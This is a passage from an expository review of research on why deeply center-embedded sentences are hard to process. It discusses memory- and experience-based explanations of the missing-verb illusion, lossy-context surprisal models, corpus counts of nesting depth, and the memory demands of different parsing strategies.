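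Vasishth and colleagues had suggested that the illusion comes from a failure of memory, but that German speakers get better at remembering expected verbs because their language makes them do it so often. Frank and colleagues reasoned that a stronger memory ought to help in English too, but the German and Dutch students showed no sign of this. Frank and colleagues also cite several studies of bilingual people that found a single working-memory capacity for both languages, which counts against the possible reply that the skill works only in the language where people acquired it.

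The illusion was stronger in the group with better English, which counts against another possible explanation, that reading in a second language uses up memory. The Dutch participants, who were studying English at university, scored an average of 28 out of 30 on a proficiency test, against 20 for the Germans. On the word after the last verb, complete sentences slowed the Dutch group by roughly 27 per cent and the German group by roughly 8 per cent. The two groups differed in other ways, and within the German group the evidence for an effect of proficiency was very weak. But native speakers of English also have the illusion, which poor English would not explain.

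Frank and colleagues conclude that readers learn the word patterns of each language separately. Three verbs in a row are much rarer in English than in German or Dutch, so after two verbs an English reader has little reason to expect a third, even when the grammar requires one. If so, more exposure should weaken the illusion, but it did not weaken during the experiments, perhaps because a handful of sentences is too few to change habits formed over years.

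### A recurrent network without a separate store

The strongest case for experience comes from a model with no added memory limit. In *Toward a Connectionist Model of Recursion in Human Linguistic Performance* (1999), Christiansen and Nick Chater trained a recurrent network on simple artificial languages. Center-embedding, crossed dependencies and right-branching structures had the same order of difficulty for the network as for people. Later work by Christiansen and his colleagues found the illusion itself in similar networks. After training on sequences of nouns and verbs, a network gave a higher probability to three nouns followed by two verbs than to three nouns followed by three verbs, although only the second sequence was grammatical.

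Training determines what goes into the network's state, which has no slots that can fill up. On this view, the limit on nesting comes from learning to predict words from a particular sample of language, so psychologists don't need to measure a memory capacity and then add it to a theory of grammar.

Frank and colleagues applied the idea to real text, using a single network that Frank had trained on more than 10 million Dutch and English sentences. They measured surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's probability given the words before it, which is higher for less expected words. At the article after the last verb, the average surprisal in Dutch was 3.49 for complete sentences and 4.40 for those missing a verb. In English the order reversed, with 2.46 for complete sentences and 2.15 for incomplete ones. The same network thus reproduced both patterns. The fit is imperfect, because Frank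 and colleagues think people's difficulty with English begins at the last verb and only shows up a word later, while the network's difference was clearest at that later word.

The networks' success does not show that memory limits are unnecessary to explain the illusion. Futrell, Gibson and Levy (2020), in *Lossy-Context Surprisal*, point out that a recurrent network already has such a limit, because its state keeps only part of the information in the preceding words. The network's weights store what it has learned about Dutch or English, while its architecture limits how much of a sentence it can carry forward in either language.

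Explaining the illusion by experience alone also has a logical problem. Sentences that begin with three nouns and two relative pronouns are rare, which explains why a reader would be surprised to meet one, but not why the last verb would be surprising. By then the reader has already seen the beginning, and anyone who remembers it and knows English can tell that a third verb must come. A reader who is surprised by that verb must have forgotten some of the beginning.

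### Forgetting words and filling them in

Futrell, Gibson and Levy therefore combine the two explanations. (Gibson is the same researcher whose capacity account ran into trouble in German.) Their theory, lossy-context surprisal, develops an earlier proposal in *Noisy-context surprisal as a human sentence processing cost model* by Futrell and Levy. In the newer theory, the reader predicts the next word from an incomplete memory of the sentence, and uses knowledge of the language to guess what is missing. For a word w and a memory r,

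difficulty of w ∝ −log p(w | r)

p(w | r) = Σ p(c | r) × p(w | c)

p(c | r) ∝ p(r | c) × p(c)

Here c ranges over the possible beginnings of the sentence, and the sum is over all of them. The third line is Bayes' rule. A beginning is a good guess if it is likely to leave the memory r and is common in the language. Since an experimenter can't see what a particular reader remembers, the predicted difficulty is an average over the memories that the true beginning might leave.

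Suppose someone has read "The report that the doctor annoyed the patient" and has forgotten the third word. It could have been "that", in which case "report" still needs a verb, or "by", in which case "annoyed" was its verb. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that these are the only candidates, that readers forget them equally often, and that the version with "by" is nine times as common. Let the probability that a verb comes next be 0.8 after "that" and 0.05 after "by". The reader then expects a verb with probability

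0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.125

which is a surprisal of 3 bits. With a perfect memory the probability would be 0.8 and the surprisal only 0.32 bits. Now replace "report" with "fact", and suppose that "that" is the version nine times as common. The reader who has forgotten the word still expects a verb with probability 0.725, or 0.46 bits. If people forget the word half the time, the average is 1.66 bits for "report" and 0.39 for "fact". The two sentences have identical structures and would need identical stacks.

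The missing-verb illusion works the same way. The defective sentence about the patient becomes grammatical if a reader misremembers its first "who" as "of". It then reads "The patient of the nurse who the clinic had hired met Jack", which needs only two verbs.

To account for German, Futrell and colleagues wrote a small probabilistic grammar of nouns, verbs, prepositions and words like "that". The English and German versions differ only in the proportion of relative clauses that end in a verb, which is 20 per cent for English and 100 per cent for German. A sentence with two such clauses, one inside the other, is therefore 25 times as probable in the German version (1 × 1 against 0.2 × 0.2). The memory model deletes each earlier symbol with the same fixed probability in both languages. At degree 2, it shows the illusion with the English grammar but not with the German one. A reader of German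 who has forgotten part of the beginning of a sentence is likely to reconstruct it correctly, because nested clauses in German usually end in a verb.

This success depends partly on how the theory models forgetting, which Futrell and colleagues call its major free parameter. The choice has some constraints, since memory of a word can fade or stay the same but cannot become more accurate unless later words supply the information again. Even so, success on a toy grammar with a convenient forgetting rule shows only that the explanation could work.

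### "Report" and "fact"

Hahn, Futrell and colleagues (2022), in *A resource-rational model of human processing of recursive linguistic structure*, replaced the toy grammar with GPT-2, a language model trained on large amounts of English text. They also fitted the forgetting rule to text instead of choosing it by hand. Their model gives each word a probability of staying in memory, which depends on the word and on how many words have followed it. They adjusted these probabilities to make Wikipedia text as predictable as possible while keeping the average number of remembered words below a set limit. The resulting model is more likely to remember recent words and rare words. It tends to forget common words like "that" and "by", since a reader can usually guess them.

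The experiments relied on differences in how often "that" follows a noun. It follows "fact" about 70 per cent of the time and "report" about 0.7 per cent. If readers reconstruct what they have forgotten, they should read the last verb of a nested sentence faster when the sentence begins with "The fact" rather than "The report". With no nested clause, they should read the verb more slowly after "The fact", because they expect "that" instead.

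A hundred English speakers took part in the first experiment and two hundred in the second. At each point in a sentence, they chose between the correct next word and an unsuitable one, and the experimenters timed the choice. The sentences ranged from "The report was surprising" at degree 0 to degree 2 versions in which a diplomat mistrusted the doctor.

| Comparison of times at the last verb | First experiment | Second experiment |
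|---|---|---|
| Degree 2 against degree 1 | 217 ms slower | 337 ms slower |
| "Fact" against "report", degree 0 | 297 ms slower | 193 ms slower |
| "Fact" against "report", degrees 1 and 2 | 166 ms faster | 105 ms faster |
| "Annoyed" against "cured" as the verb before it | not tested | 96 ms slower |

The last row covers a second kind of clue, the verb's meaning. A report can annoy a patient but can't cure one, so "cured" makes it harder to misremember the sentence as being about a report by a doctor. Readers were faster after verbs like "cured". The intervals for the noun effects are wide (41 to 297 ms for the 166 ms estimate), but the nouns had an effect in both experiments.

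Neither memory nor expectation alone predicts the results in this table. A limit on stack size predicts the first row, but it also predicts that the noun has no effect. Surprisal with perfect memory predicts the effect at degree 0 but not the reversal in nested sentences. Hahn and colleagues also tried simpler kinds of forgetting. When every word was equally likely to be remembered, the model predicted the noun effect but not the effect of depth. When the model remembered only the last few words, it predicted the effect of depth but not the faster times for "fact" in nested sentences. Their full model also predicted reading times on the ordinary filler sentences better than surprisal with perfect memory or dependency locality theory did.

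The model's predictions also depended on how many words it retained. When it retained 17 or more on average, its predictions looked much like ordinary surprisal, and at 4 or fewer they hardly varied among the nested sentences. The human pattern appeared between these levels, and Hahn and colleagues report the results for an average of 10 words. They did not measure any participant's memory, so this figure describes the model, not human memory capacity.

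In a third experiment, people completed sentences such as "The report that the doctor who the diplomat...", which needs three verbs. They often supplied fewer, but made this mistake less often when the first noun was one often followed by "that". The pattern held in English (80 participants), Spanish (60) and German (60). Hahn and colleagues put the whole German structure inside a further clause ("Klaus said that..."), which raises its difficulty to nearly the English level, and many German speakers then left out a verb. German speakers therefore appear to be less prone to this mistake than English speakers, but not immune to it.

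Zhang and Gibson (2026), in *Noisy memory encoding explains negative polarity illusions*, extend the account to sentences with "ever". This word normally needs a negative word such as "no" in the right position, as in "No student has ever been to Antarctica". When people have to judge quickly, they sometimes accept "The authors that no critics recommended have ever received acknowledgment", where "no" is in the wrong clause. Zhang and Gibson propose that readers remember both "the" and "no" but swap them, which should happen more often between similar words. In six experiments without time pressure, each with about fifty people, only "many" with "few" and "most" with "few" produced an illusion. These were the two most similar pairs by a measure of how words are used in text. "The" with "no" did not produce an illusion. The results support the idea that readers reconstruct sentences from imperfect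 memories, but Zhang and Gibson had to add swaps to the account, since swapping two words is a different error from losing one.

### Memory and experience in step 2

Step 2 of the argument from limited memory says that people cannot process deep center-embedding because their working memory is small. The illusion supports a version of this claim in which memory and experience are both necessary. Readers must be forgetting part of the sentence, because otherwise they would know that another verb was coming. The loss does harm only when they cannot guess the lost part well, and how well they can guess depends on the language and even on the first noun.

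In the models that fit the data best, readers forget individual words, mostly short and common ones, rather than dropping the third clause from a stack that holds two. The same amount of forgetting can ruin one sentence of degree 2 and leave another intact. Xu and Futrell (2026), in *Strategic resource allocation in memory encoding*, likewise start from a limited working memory and ask how people use it efficiently. Similarity between nouns may also cause errors, but the experiments by Hahn and colleagues were not designed to test this.

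On the lossy-context account, the rarity of deep nesting is one of the causes of its difficulty, which also complicates step 3, where rarity is treated as a consequence. On this account, English readers are bad at reconstructing the beginning of a doubly nested sentence because they seldom see one. If English speakers nested clauses more often, people with the same working memory would follow them better.

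## How deep nesting goes in real text and speech

Memory-based and experience-based explanations both assume that deep nesting is rare. The most detailed evidence is Karlsson's collection of 119 multiple center-embeddings from English, Finnish, French, German, Latin, Swedish and Danish. Levinson (2013) gives some of the counts behind it in *Recursion in pragmatics*. In the Brown corpus, about a million words of American prose, 57 per cent of clauses contain an embedded clause. Of these embeddings, 76 per cent come at the end of the larger clause, 13 per cent at the beginning and only 11 per cent in the middle.

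The corpora contained no sentence of degree 3. Thirteen turned up in historical texts that Karlsson and earlier scholars had combed by hand, and according to Levinson these are all the cases anyone has found in Western literature. In speech, Karlsson found three sentences of degree 2 and nothing deeper. These counts are the basis for the often-quoted maximum of three in writing. (Trotzke, Bader and Frazier (2013), in *Third Factors and the Performance Interface in Language Design*, give the size of the collection as 132 instead of 119. The difference is exactly thirteen, so one total may include the degree 3 sentences and the other leave them out.)

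In most of the examples, a relative clause identifies the subject of the clause above it. Karlsson also disputes the common view that a clause is harder to nest inside another of its own kind. Both relative clauses and that-clauses attached to nouns, as in "the fact that...", do nest centrally inside clauses of their own kind. This counts against Miller and Chomsky's idea that interruption by a clause of the same kind makes nesting difficult.

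### From a limit of one to a limit of three

Earlier linguists put the limit lower. In 1969 Peter Reich proposed a finite-state grammar for English that allows sentences of degree 1 and nothing deeper. In 1977 Reich and Gary Dell wrote that the known English examples of deeper nesting could be counted "on the thumbs of one hand". Even linguists who considered such sentences grammatical thought it pointless to look for them.

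*From central embedding to empirical linguistics* (Sampson, 1996) describes how this consensus broke down. Sampson was explaining the consensus to a seminar in Switzerland when Anne De Roeck asked whether "sentences that people you know produce are easier to understand". Sampson was well into an answer before noticing that the question contained a clause nested in a nested clause. The group then started collecting real examples and published them in 1982 as *A myth about centre-embedding*.

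*On the Distribution of Deep Clausal Embeddings* (Blasi, Cotterell and colleagues, 2019) lists the 1982 paper as proposing a limit of two. But Sampson, who co-wrote the 1982 paper, describes it as a rebuttal of the limit of one and mentions that some of its examples had more than two layers.

More than half of those first examples came from a single book, and most of the others from a very formal Swiss newspaper, so Sampson kept looking. He found more in a British tabloid, a children's adventure story, a weak student's essay and a 1693 marble inscription in Pisa. A vice-admiral's letter to *The Times* reaches degree 3 if phrases built on "failing" and "to deselect" count as clauses, so the maximum depends partly on how a clause is defined.

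In the autumn of 1993, Sampson spent a month noting every case in his ordinary reading of a clause in the middle of a clause that was itself in the middle of another. He found seven, including "When the pain, which nobody who has not experienced it can imagine, finally arrives". If he read between 50,000 and 100,000 words a day, that is roughly one case per 250,000 to 500,000 words. The true rate would be higher if he missed some.

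There are two other estimates of the frequency. Davis and Kluender, in *Referential and lexical-semantic factors in center-embedding*, cite Karlsson for a rate of about one English sentence in 5,000. Trotzke and colleagues report that Bader searched nearly 1.28 billion words of German from the web and found 351 relative clauses center-embedded in center-embedded relative clauses, and practically no deeper cases. The table assumes an average sentence of 20 words.

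| Estimate | What it counts | Words per case |
|---|---|---|
| Karlsson, from Davis and Kluender | clauses of several kinds, English | 100,000 |
| Sampson | clauses of several kinds, English | 250,000 to 500,000 |
| Bader, from Trotzke and colleagues | relative clauses only, German | 3.6 million |

Much of the spread probably comes from researchers counting different structures, since a relative clause inside a relative clause is only one way to reach degree 2.

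Sampson was unsure whether writers actually avoid such sentences. English prefers right-branching structures, and this preference alone would make multiple center-embedding uncommon. The Brown figures allow a rough check. If 57 per cent of clauses contain an embedding and 11 per cent of embeddings are central, about one clause in sixteen has another clause in its middle. If embedded clauses were interrupted as often as main clauses, degree 2 would occur in about one sentence in 250 (16 × 16 = 256). Karlsson's rate of one in 5,000 is about twenty times lower.

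Mixing clauses and sentences in the calculation cannot explain a gap that large, but the gap could still have a mundane cause. Embedded clauses often have a pronoun as their subject, and a pronoun seldom takes a relative clause. In "the book I bought", for example, there is no natural place for another clause between "I" and "bought".

### The textbook type

The standard example is Chomsky and Miller's "The rat the cat the dog chased killed ate the malt". The dog chased the cat and the cat killed the rat, so each relative clause describes the object of its own verb. Karlsson found no example of this type and proposed a constraint against it.

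The German search did find sentences in which both relative pronouns are objects. In the 237 sentences that Trotzke and colleagues break down, the outer relative pronoun was an object 16.5 per cent of the time and the inner one 21.5 per cent. If the two were independent, both would be objects in 3.5 per cent of sentences, or 8.4 of the 237, and the actual number was ten. Such sentences are thus about as frequent as one would expect from the general rarity of object relatives, so no special constraint is needed to explain why there are so few.

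At the German rate, 119 pairs of nested relative clauses would include about five of the textbook type. Karlsson's collection also contains other kinds of clause, so the expected number is lower and finding none is only mildly surprising.

English also has sentences of this type. Davis and Kluender collected real examples, including "Something which every child you've met has taken for granted is seen as strange". Here "something" is the object of "taken" and "child" is the object of "met", as in the sentence about the rat. De Roeck's question has the same structure, but De Roeck composed it as a test.

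The sentence about the child is much easier, probably because its inner subjects are "every child" and "you", much like "everyone" and "I" in Bever's sentence about the reporter. Davis and Kluender found this pattern throughout their collection. The outermost subject is usually definite, the middle one is general ("people", "every child"), and the innermost clause has a pronoun subject or no separate subject. Writers who nest clauses twice mostly do it the way Warren and Gibson's participants found easiest.

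Experimenters have often used sentences with three full nouns and two object relatives. Participants' failures on these sentences are good evidence about that combination, but they don't show that readers fail on the degree-2 sentences people actually write.

### Clauses at the beginning and end of a sentence

Karlsson also studied embedding at the beginning and end of sentences. At the beginning, clauses nest at most two deep. The outer clause is typically an if-clause, and the inner clause is its subject, as in "If what she says is true, we should leave".

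There is no grammatical limit on how deeply clauses can nest at the end of other clauses. *Multiple final embedding of clauses*, which draws on English, Finnish, German and Swedish, reports that each further level is about seven times rarer than the one before, down to level 4 or 5. Speakers and writers avoid going deeper than three levels in simple varieties of a language and five in complex ones. Ancient Greek had much the same pattern by 300 BC.

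The factor of seven is a useful comparison for center-embedding because it evidently shows that frequency can fall steeply with depth even when unfinished clauses don't accumulate. A right-branching sentence never has more than one subject still without its verb, yet each extra level makes it much less common. *Multiple final embedding of clauses* describes the restrictions as stylistic preferences, although it ultimately traces them to how people process language.

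Center-embedding declines faster, at least at first. It falls by a factor of about 300, from one clause in sixteen at degree 1 to one sentence in 5,000 at degree 2. In Karlsson's collection, sentences of degree 2 outnumber those of degree 3 by only eight or ten to one, but scholars chose many of these examples because they were remarkable, so the collection contains too many of degree 3.

### The heavy tail

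Blasi and colleagues seem to contradict this. They ran an automatic parser over Wikipedia and news text in 17 languages, not including English. The text contained about 536 million sentences, ranging from 1.4 million in Slovenian to 214 million in German. They found no point at which embedding stopped. Its frequency fell steeply over the first few levels and then more and more slowly, and most of the languages had examples at depths up to 20. Statisticians call this a heavy tail, meaning that extreme cases are much more common than they would be if each level were rarer than the last by a constant factor.

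They measure depth by counting the embedding links between a clause and the main clause, and state that they do not distinguish center-embedding from "tail" embedding at the end. Their depth can therefore be higher than the embedding degree. In their example, "the girl who likes cars that run fast has arrived", the depth is 2, but the embedding degree is 1 because "that run fast" comes at the end of the clause about liking cars. "Mary knows that John thinks that Mark likes chocolate" would also have a depth of 2 by their method, although its degree is 0.

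So the heavy tail is compatible with a limit of three levels of center-embedding. All the very deep sentences could be right-branching, and most of them surely are, because center-embedding is so rare.

The deepest cases are harder to reconcile with the figures for final embedding. Even if all 536 million sentences had an embedded clause, a sevenfold drop at each level would leave about two sentences at level 11 and none at level 15. Karlsson claimed the sevenfold drop only for the first few levels, and the decline may be slower after that. Blasi and colleagues also found that a small proportion of the deepest cases were garbled text, such as tables that the software had treated as prose. They had no estimate of how many errors the parser made.

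Blasi and colleagues also found that clauses get shorter as they get deeper, by about 23 per cent per level in German. The trend was significant in every language except Latvian, and they take it as a sign that deeper nesting is harder to process. They then tested whether writers keep long sentences shallow. For each sentence with eight or more embeddings, they built 100 artificial trees with the same number of clauses, and the same number of clauses attached to any one clause, but otherwise arranged at random. The real sentences were on average neither shallower nor deeper than the artificial ones.

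The comparison shows that writers do not avoid depth in general once they have decided to use many clauses. Nobody has published the same test for center-embedding. Such a test would have to track whether each clause interrupts the one above it or follows it.

### How many sentences a ceiling requires

Karlsson set his maximum at degree 3 because he found no sentences of degree 4. The strength of this evidence depends on how many he should have expected to find.

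Suppose that a fraction p of sentences have degree 2, and that each further degree is r times rarer. In a sample of N sentences, the expected number of degree 4 is

N × p / r²

If the expected number is m, the chance of finding none at all is e⁻ᵐ. This falls to 5 per cent when m is about 3. A search that finds nothing is therefore reasonable evidence against the steady decline, and in favour of some kind of ceiling, once

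N = 3r² / p

The table gives this number for two values of p. One is Karlsson's rate for English, 1 in 5,000. The other is the rate for nested relative clauses in the German web corpus, about 1 in 182,000 if sentences average 20 words.

| Each degree rarer by | Sentences needed, English rate | Sentences needed, German rate |
|---|---|---|
| 7 times | 735,000 | 27 million |
| 10 times | 1.5 million | 55 million |
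| 100 times | 150 million | 5.5 billion |
| 300 times | 1.35 billion | 49 billion |

The Brown corpus has roughly 50,000 sentences, which is too small for any row of the table. If frequency falls sevenfold with each added degree of nesting, the expected counts are ten sentences of degree 2, one or two of degree 3, and 0.2 of degree 4. It is therefore unsurprising to find none beyond degree 2.

The German corpus has about 64 million sentences by the same estimate, which is enough for the first two rows. A sevenfold decline would have left 50 relative clauses of degree 3, and a tenfold decline 35, but Bader found practically none. So in German relative clauses, center-embedding becomes much more than ten times rarer between degrees 2 and 3.

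That might be a ceiling at two or a very steep decline. If the factor is 100, the corpus should contain three or four sentences of degree 3, which is hard to distinguish from "practically none". Testing for a ceiling at three would then take 5.5 billion sentences, about 85 times as many as the corpus has. The steeper the decline, the weaker the absence of degree 4 is as evidence of a ceiling.

Karlsson's thirteen historical examples can't fill the gap. They come from centuries of scholarly reading, and nobody knows how many sentences the scholars read to find them, so there is no N to put into the formula. Three is the maximum people have found, but without N we can't calculate a margin of error for it as an estimate of what writers can produce.

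### What parsers miss and what they invent

Samples of billions of sentences now exist, but they are too large to search without software. In *Automatic Extraction of Clausal Embedding Based on Large-Scale English Text Data* (2025), Carslaw, Milton and colleagues extracted nearly 29 million embedded clauses from part of Dolma, an open collection of text for training language models. Their program looks for clauses that complete the meaning of a verb or adjective, as in "Mary hopes that John likes chocolate". It deliberately discards relative clauses, which make up most center-embeddings, and the paper gives no counts by depth, so the dataset can't confirm or refute Karlsson's maximum.

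It does indicate how reliable such searches are. In sentences the researchers had annotated by hand, the program found 94 per cent of embedded clauses when the sentence had only one, and 83 per cent when it had several. It got the boundaries right for 87 per cent of the clauses it found. Measuring embedding degree depends on those boundaries, because a clause is central only if words of the outer clause follow it. If boundary errors were independent, the program would get all three clauses' boundaries right in only about two-thirds of the sentences where it found three embedded clauses.

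Researchers need a larger sample when a parser misses cases. If it finds only half of all degree 4 sentences, they need twice as many sentences to get the same evidence.

False alarms are a bigger problem because they can outnumber the real cases. For example, if degree 3 occurred once in 50,000 sentences and a parser mistakenly reported it once in 10,000, five out of six reported cases would be wrong.

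Carslaw and colleagues ran into this problem with a different rare construction. Linguists have claimed that adjectives like "happy" and "surprised" do not combine with clauses that begin with "whether". Among nearly 224,000 clauses with such adjectives, the program found 293 apparent exceptions. Many were mistakes, such as "you're happy whether you're with him or...", where "whether" means "regardless of whether", but a few seemed real. The researchers had to read the examples to tell which were which, and anyone who claims to have found center-embedding of degree 4 in a parsed corpus will have to do the same.

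### Speech and dialogue

A memory limit should show more clearly in speech than in writing. Karlsson's three examples of degree 2 suggest that speakers hardly ever go beyond degree 1. Sampson cites other cases, from a prime minister in the House of Commons and from Richard Feynman's Nobel Prize address, which mentions the odds that "the general thing that everybody's working on will be wrong". Sampson also points out that nested clauses are hard to notice by ear, so people who listen for examples will undercount them.

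*Self-embedding and complexity in oral registers* (2018) compares how deeply German speakers nest clauses, verb phrases and noun phrases inside others of the same type in public and private conversation. Speakers nested more deeply in public, and in private they tended to avoid center-embedding in particular. Their memory capacity presumably did not change with the audience, so at least part of the variation comes from how formal or careful they were trying to be.

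Comparisons of speech with writing usually involve different people and different topics. Lehmann, in *Mode variation in clausal complexity in German and Persian*, had the same people tell the same story aloud and in writing. In both languages, they used more embedded clauses in writing and embedded them more deeply. Writing could have this effect because it reduces the load on memory, but also because it gives people more time to plan or because schools teach a more elaborate style for it.

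Levinson presents a stronger challenge to the memory explanation. In conversation, people often answer a question with another question, and the exchanges nest like clauses. A customer asks whether a shop has master carbons. The assistant says yes and asks what kind, and the customer asks how many kinds there are. The assistant answers, the customer chooses a kind, and the assistant goes to get it. The exchanges end in the reverse of the order they began, so this is nesting of degree 2. That depth is routine in dialogue, and Levinson reports cases of at least degree 6. Levinson argues that if people can keep track of six unfinished exchanges, it is doubtful that a general shortage of memory explains their trouble with two unfinished clauses.

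Nested questions in a shop conversation place different demands on memory than nested clauses do. Each question is a complete sentence that the listener can store as a chunk, unlike an unfinished clause. Two people also share the remembering, and the customer still standing at the counter is a reminder that the original request is open. Levinson's examples show that people have no general inability to return to an interrupted exchange, but they don't rule out a limit on holding sentence fragments in memory.

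### Easier ways to say the same thing

Writers rarely need to nest clauses, because most languages offer an alternative. German speakers can move a relative clause to the end of the sentence, which linguists call extraposition. Trotzke and colleagues quote a German example that means, roughly, "The ghost of Tom Donovan has returned, who was killed in an explosion." The main clause is complete before the relative clause begins.

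Bader compared doubly nested relative clauses with versions in which one or both clauses had moved. Sentences that kept both relative clauses in the middle of the main clause were rare, even when the second followed the first and the degree was therefore only 1. These rare sentences all had a long interruption between a noun and its verb. At both degree 1 and degree 2, whether writers moved a clause depended on how much material it would have to move past. They nearly always moved it if only the verb was in the way, and usually left it in place if there was anything else.

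When German speakers had to judge such sentences quickly, they accepted the doubly nested ones almost three-quarters of the time. Moving the relative clauses to the end raised acceptance by only about 9 percentage points. Yet the doubly nested construction turns up only once in 3.6 million words. A slightly better option seems to be enough to make writers avoid double nesting almost completely.

Some languages use little embedding of any kind. Levinson gives rates of 7 per cent for Mohawk, 6 per cent for Gunwinggu and 2 per cent for Kathlamet, against 57 per cent in the Brown corpus. Differences in working memory between peoples do not plausibly explain a gap that large. Speakers can put two short sentences side by side and leave the listener to work out the connection, as in "John came in. Harry abruptly left." Ernest Hemingway wrote English in much this way. Levinson rewrote a passage from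 a Hemingway short story with the clauses embedded, and judged that the change lost the style without adding anything of interest.

Literary fashion can also make nested clauses more common. Karlsson traces multiple center-embedding to the periodic style of Aristotle, Cicero and Livy, in which long sentences are not complete until the end. On this account, the construction arose with written language and spread as writers imitated Greek and Latin models. The marble inscription in Pisa, which has two relative clauses nested inside a third, belongs to that tradition. If fashion could make such sentences more common, its decline could make them rarer again without any change in readers' memories.

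## How nesting depth becomes memory load in a parser

Whether a limit on nesting also limits a reader's memory load depends on the order in which the reader builds up the phrases.

Linguists draw the structure of a sentence as a tree, with the whole sentence at the top, phrases below it and the words at the bottom. A top-down parser starts by predicting a sentence, divides it into the phrases it predicts the sentence will contain, and keeps dividing the leftmost one until it reaches a word. Its stack holds the predicted parts it hasn't yet found. A bottom-up parser starts with the words and joins them into a phrase only when every part of the phrase is there, so its stack holds finished pieces that it hasn't yet joined into a larger phrase. A left-corner parser reads the first part of a phrase, identifies from it what kind of phrase has begun, and then predicts the rest. Its stack holds phrases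 that have begun but not ended.

The tables below trace the three stacks on sentences of equal length, counting a noun and its article as one word. They are for a parser that always guesses the structure correctly. Each row shows the stack after the parser has done all it can with that row's word. The first sentence is left-branching.

| Word read | Top-down | Bottom-up | Left-corner |
|---|---|---|---|
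| Kim's | 4 nouns, verb | Kim's | phrase lacking a noun |
| brother's | 3 nouns, verb | Kim's brother's | phrase lacking a noun |
| friend's | 2 nouns, verb | Kim's ... friend's | phrase lacking a noun |
| teacher's | noun, verb | Kim's ... teacher's | phrase lacking a noun |
| car | verb | Kim's ... car | sentence lacking a verb |
| broke | empty | whole sentence | empty |

The top-down parser must predict four more nouns and a verb before it can accept "Kim's", and each further possessor adds another item to hold in memory. The other two parsers never hold more than one item. In a right-branching sentence, the bottom-up parser has the heavy memory load, because no phrase is complete until the last word.

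| Word read | Top-down | Bottom-up | Left-corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | verb phrase | Ann | sentence lacking a verb phrase |
| thinks | clause | Ann, thinks | sentence lacking a clause |
| Bob | verb phrase | Ann, thinks, Bob | sentence lacking a verb phrase |
| knows | clause | Ann, thinks, Bob, knows | sentence lacking a clause |
| Cleo | verb phrase | Ann, thinks, Bob, knows, Cleo | sentence lacking a verb phrase |
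| left | empty | whole sentence | empty |

With center-embedding, all three stacks grow.

| Word read | Top-down | Bottom-up | Left-corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| the rat | relative clause, verb | the rat | phrase lacking a relative clause |
| the cat | relative clause, 2 verbs | the rat, the cat | 2 phrases, each lacking a relative clause |
| the dog | 3 verbs | the rat, the cat, the dog | phrase lacking a relative clause, phrase lacking a verb |
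| bit | 2 verbs | the rat, the cat the dog bit | phrase lacking a verb |
| chased | verb | the rat ... chased | sentence lacking a verb |
| died | empty | whole sentence | empty |

One more nested clause would add one item to each peak. The left-corner parser's stack peaks at two items, even though three subjects still lack verbs, because "the dog" begins the relative clause that the parser has already predicted after "the cat".

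### Yngve's limit

The first theory to derive a limit on sentence structure from a limit on memory used the top-down order. Yngve (1959), in *A Model and a Hypothesis for Language Structure*, described a mechanism that applies grammar rules in an order that produces the words one at a time. While it produces one word, it has to store the phrases that it will produce later. The depth of a word is the number of left branches between it and the top of the tree, which is also the number of phrases stored while the word is produced. "Kim's" in the first table has a depth of five. Yngve (1960) proposed that depth never exceeds a fixed limit, perhaps seven.

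Under this theory, right-branching adds no memory load and left-branching adds a lot. This fits English reasonably well, but not Japanese or Turkish, where left-branching is normal. Robert Lees and others objected that the constraints on depth in such languages look quite different from those in English, and that a limit that comes from human memory should not change with the language.

English doesn't show the predicted limit either. *Depth in English grammar*, a corpus study from 1997, found a marked bias against left-branching but no sharp cutoff. It also compared six ways of counting left branches, only one of which gave nearly constant figures across real sentences. Left-branching may still make sentences harder to process. Cheung and Kemper (1992) cite experiments in which elderly adults had more difficulty recalling and imitating left-branching sentences.

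### Attaching a phrase before it is finished

In *Memory Requirements and Local Ambiguities of Parsing Strategies* (1991), Abney and Johnson calculated the minimum memory a parser needs for each order of building the tree. They counted every node (a word or phrase) that the parser has built but that still lacks its parent or one of its parts. An earlier proposal by Lyn Frazier stopped counting a node once it had a parent, so it left out phrases still missing their last words.

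The table gives the peak for a sentence of n words in which every phrase has two parts. The halves are rounded up or down, depending on which way the tree branches first. The numbers are higher than those in the traces because the table counts single nodes, which are smaller units than the items on those stacks.

| Parser | Left-branching | Right-branching | Center-embedded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-down | n | 2 | n/2 + 1 |
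| Bottom-up | 3 | n + 1 | n/2 + 2 |
| Left-corner, arc-standard | constant | grows with n | grows with n |
| Left-corner, arc-eager | 2 | 3 | n/2 + 1 |

Only the last row matches which sentences people find hard. A bottom-up parser needs about twice as much memory for a long right-branching sentence as for a center-embedded one of the same length. If people parsed that way, Fodor's easy paraphrase about the fox, the cat and the dog would be harder than the original.

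The two left-corner rows differ in when the parser attaches a phrase to its parent. An arc-eager parser does so as soon as both exist, while an arc-standard parser waits until the phrase is complete. After "Ann thinks", the arc-standard parser holds two items, a sentence lacking a verb phrase and a verb phrase lacking a clause. The arc-eager parser merges them into a sentence lacking a clause. By "Cleo", the arc-standard stack has five items and the arc-eager stack still has one.

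A year later, Resnik argued in *Left-Corner Parsing and Psychological Plausibility* that this merging, which computational linguists call composition, matters more than the left-corner order itself. Philip Johnson-Laird had proposed left-corner parsing as a model of human readers in 1983 and written it out as a stack machine. Resnik traced that machine on "John likes Mary" and found that it left an item on the stack that it could have removed at once. On longer right-branching sentences, these items accumulate without limit. Adding a rule that lets the machine merge two unfinished phrases prevents this buildup.

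The same rule would not help a top-down or bottom-up parser, because neither ever has two unfinished phrases where one is the missing part of the other.

Resnik also found a weakness in counting nodes. Some parsers work top-down but build each phrase only after its parts, so a count of built nodes leaves out all their predictions. Comparing parsers by the size of an explicit stack is fairer.

Early attachment saves memory but requires more guessing. In "John prepared the cat's dinner", a parser that composes whenever it can will make "the cat" the object of "prepared", then have to correct this because the object is "the cat's dinner". Abney and Johnson describe this as a general trade-off. A parser that commits early reaches more points where several continuations are possible, and it must either accept some errors or keep several analyses going at once. Keeping several analyses also uses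 memory, which stack depth does not include.

### Stack depth in English

A treebank is a corpus in which annotators have drawn the tree for every sentence, so researchers can calculate how much memory each tree would require. *Broad-Coverage Parsing Using Human-Like Memory Constraints* (Schuler, AbdelRahman and colleagues, 2010) reports this calculation for about 92,000 sentences from telephone conversations and 40,000 from the *Wall Street Journal*. It uses a close relative of the arc-eager left-corner parser, in which each memory element holds one unfinished phrase and records which part it lacks, such as a sentence lacking a noun phrase. The table gives the percentage of sentences that fit into each number of elements.

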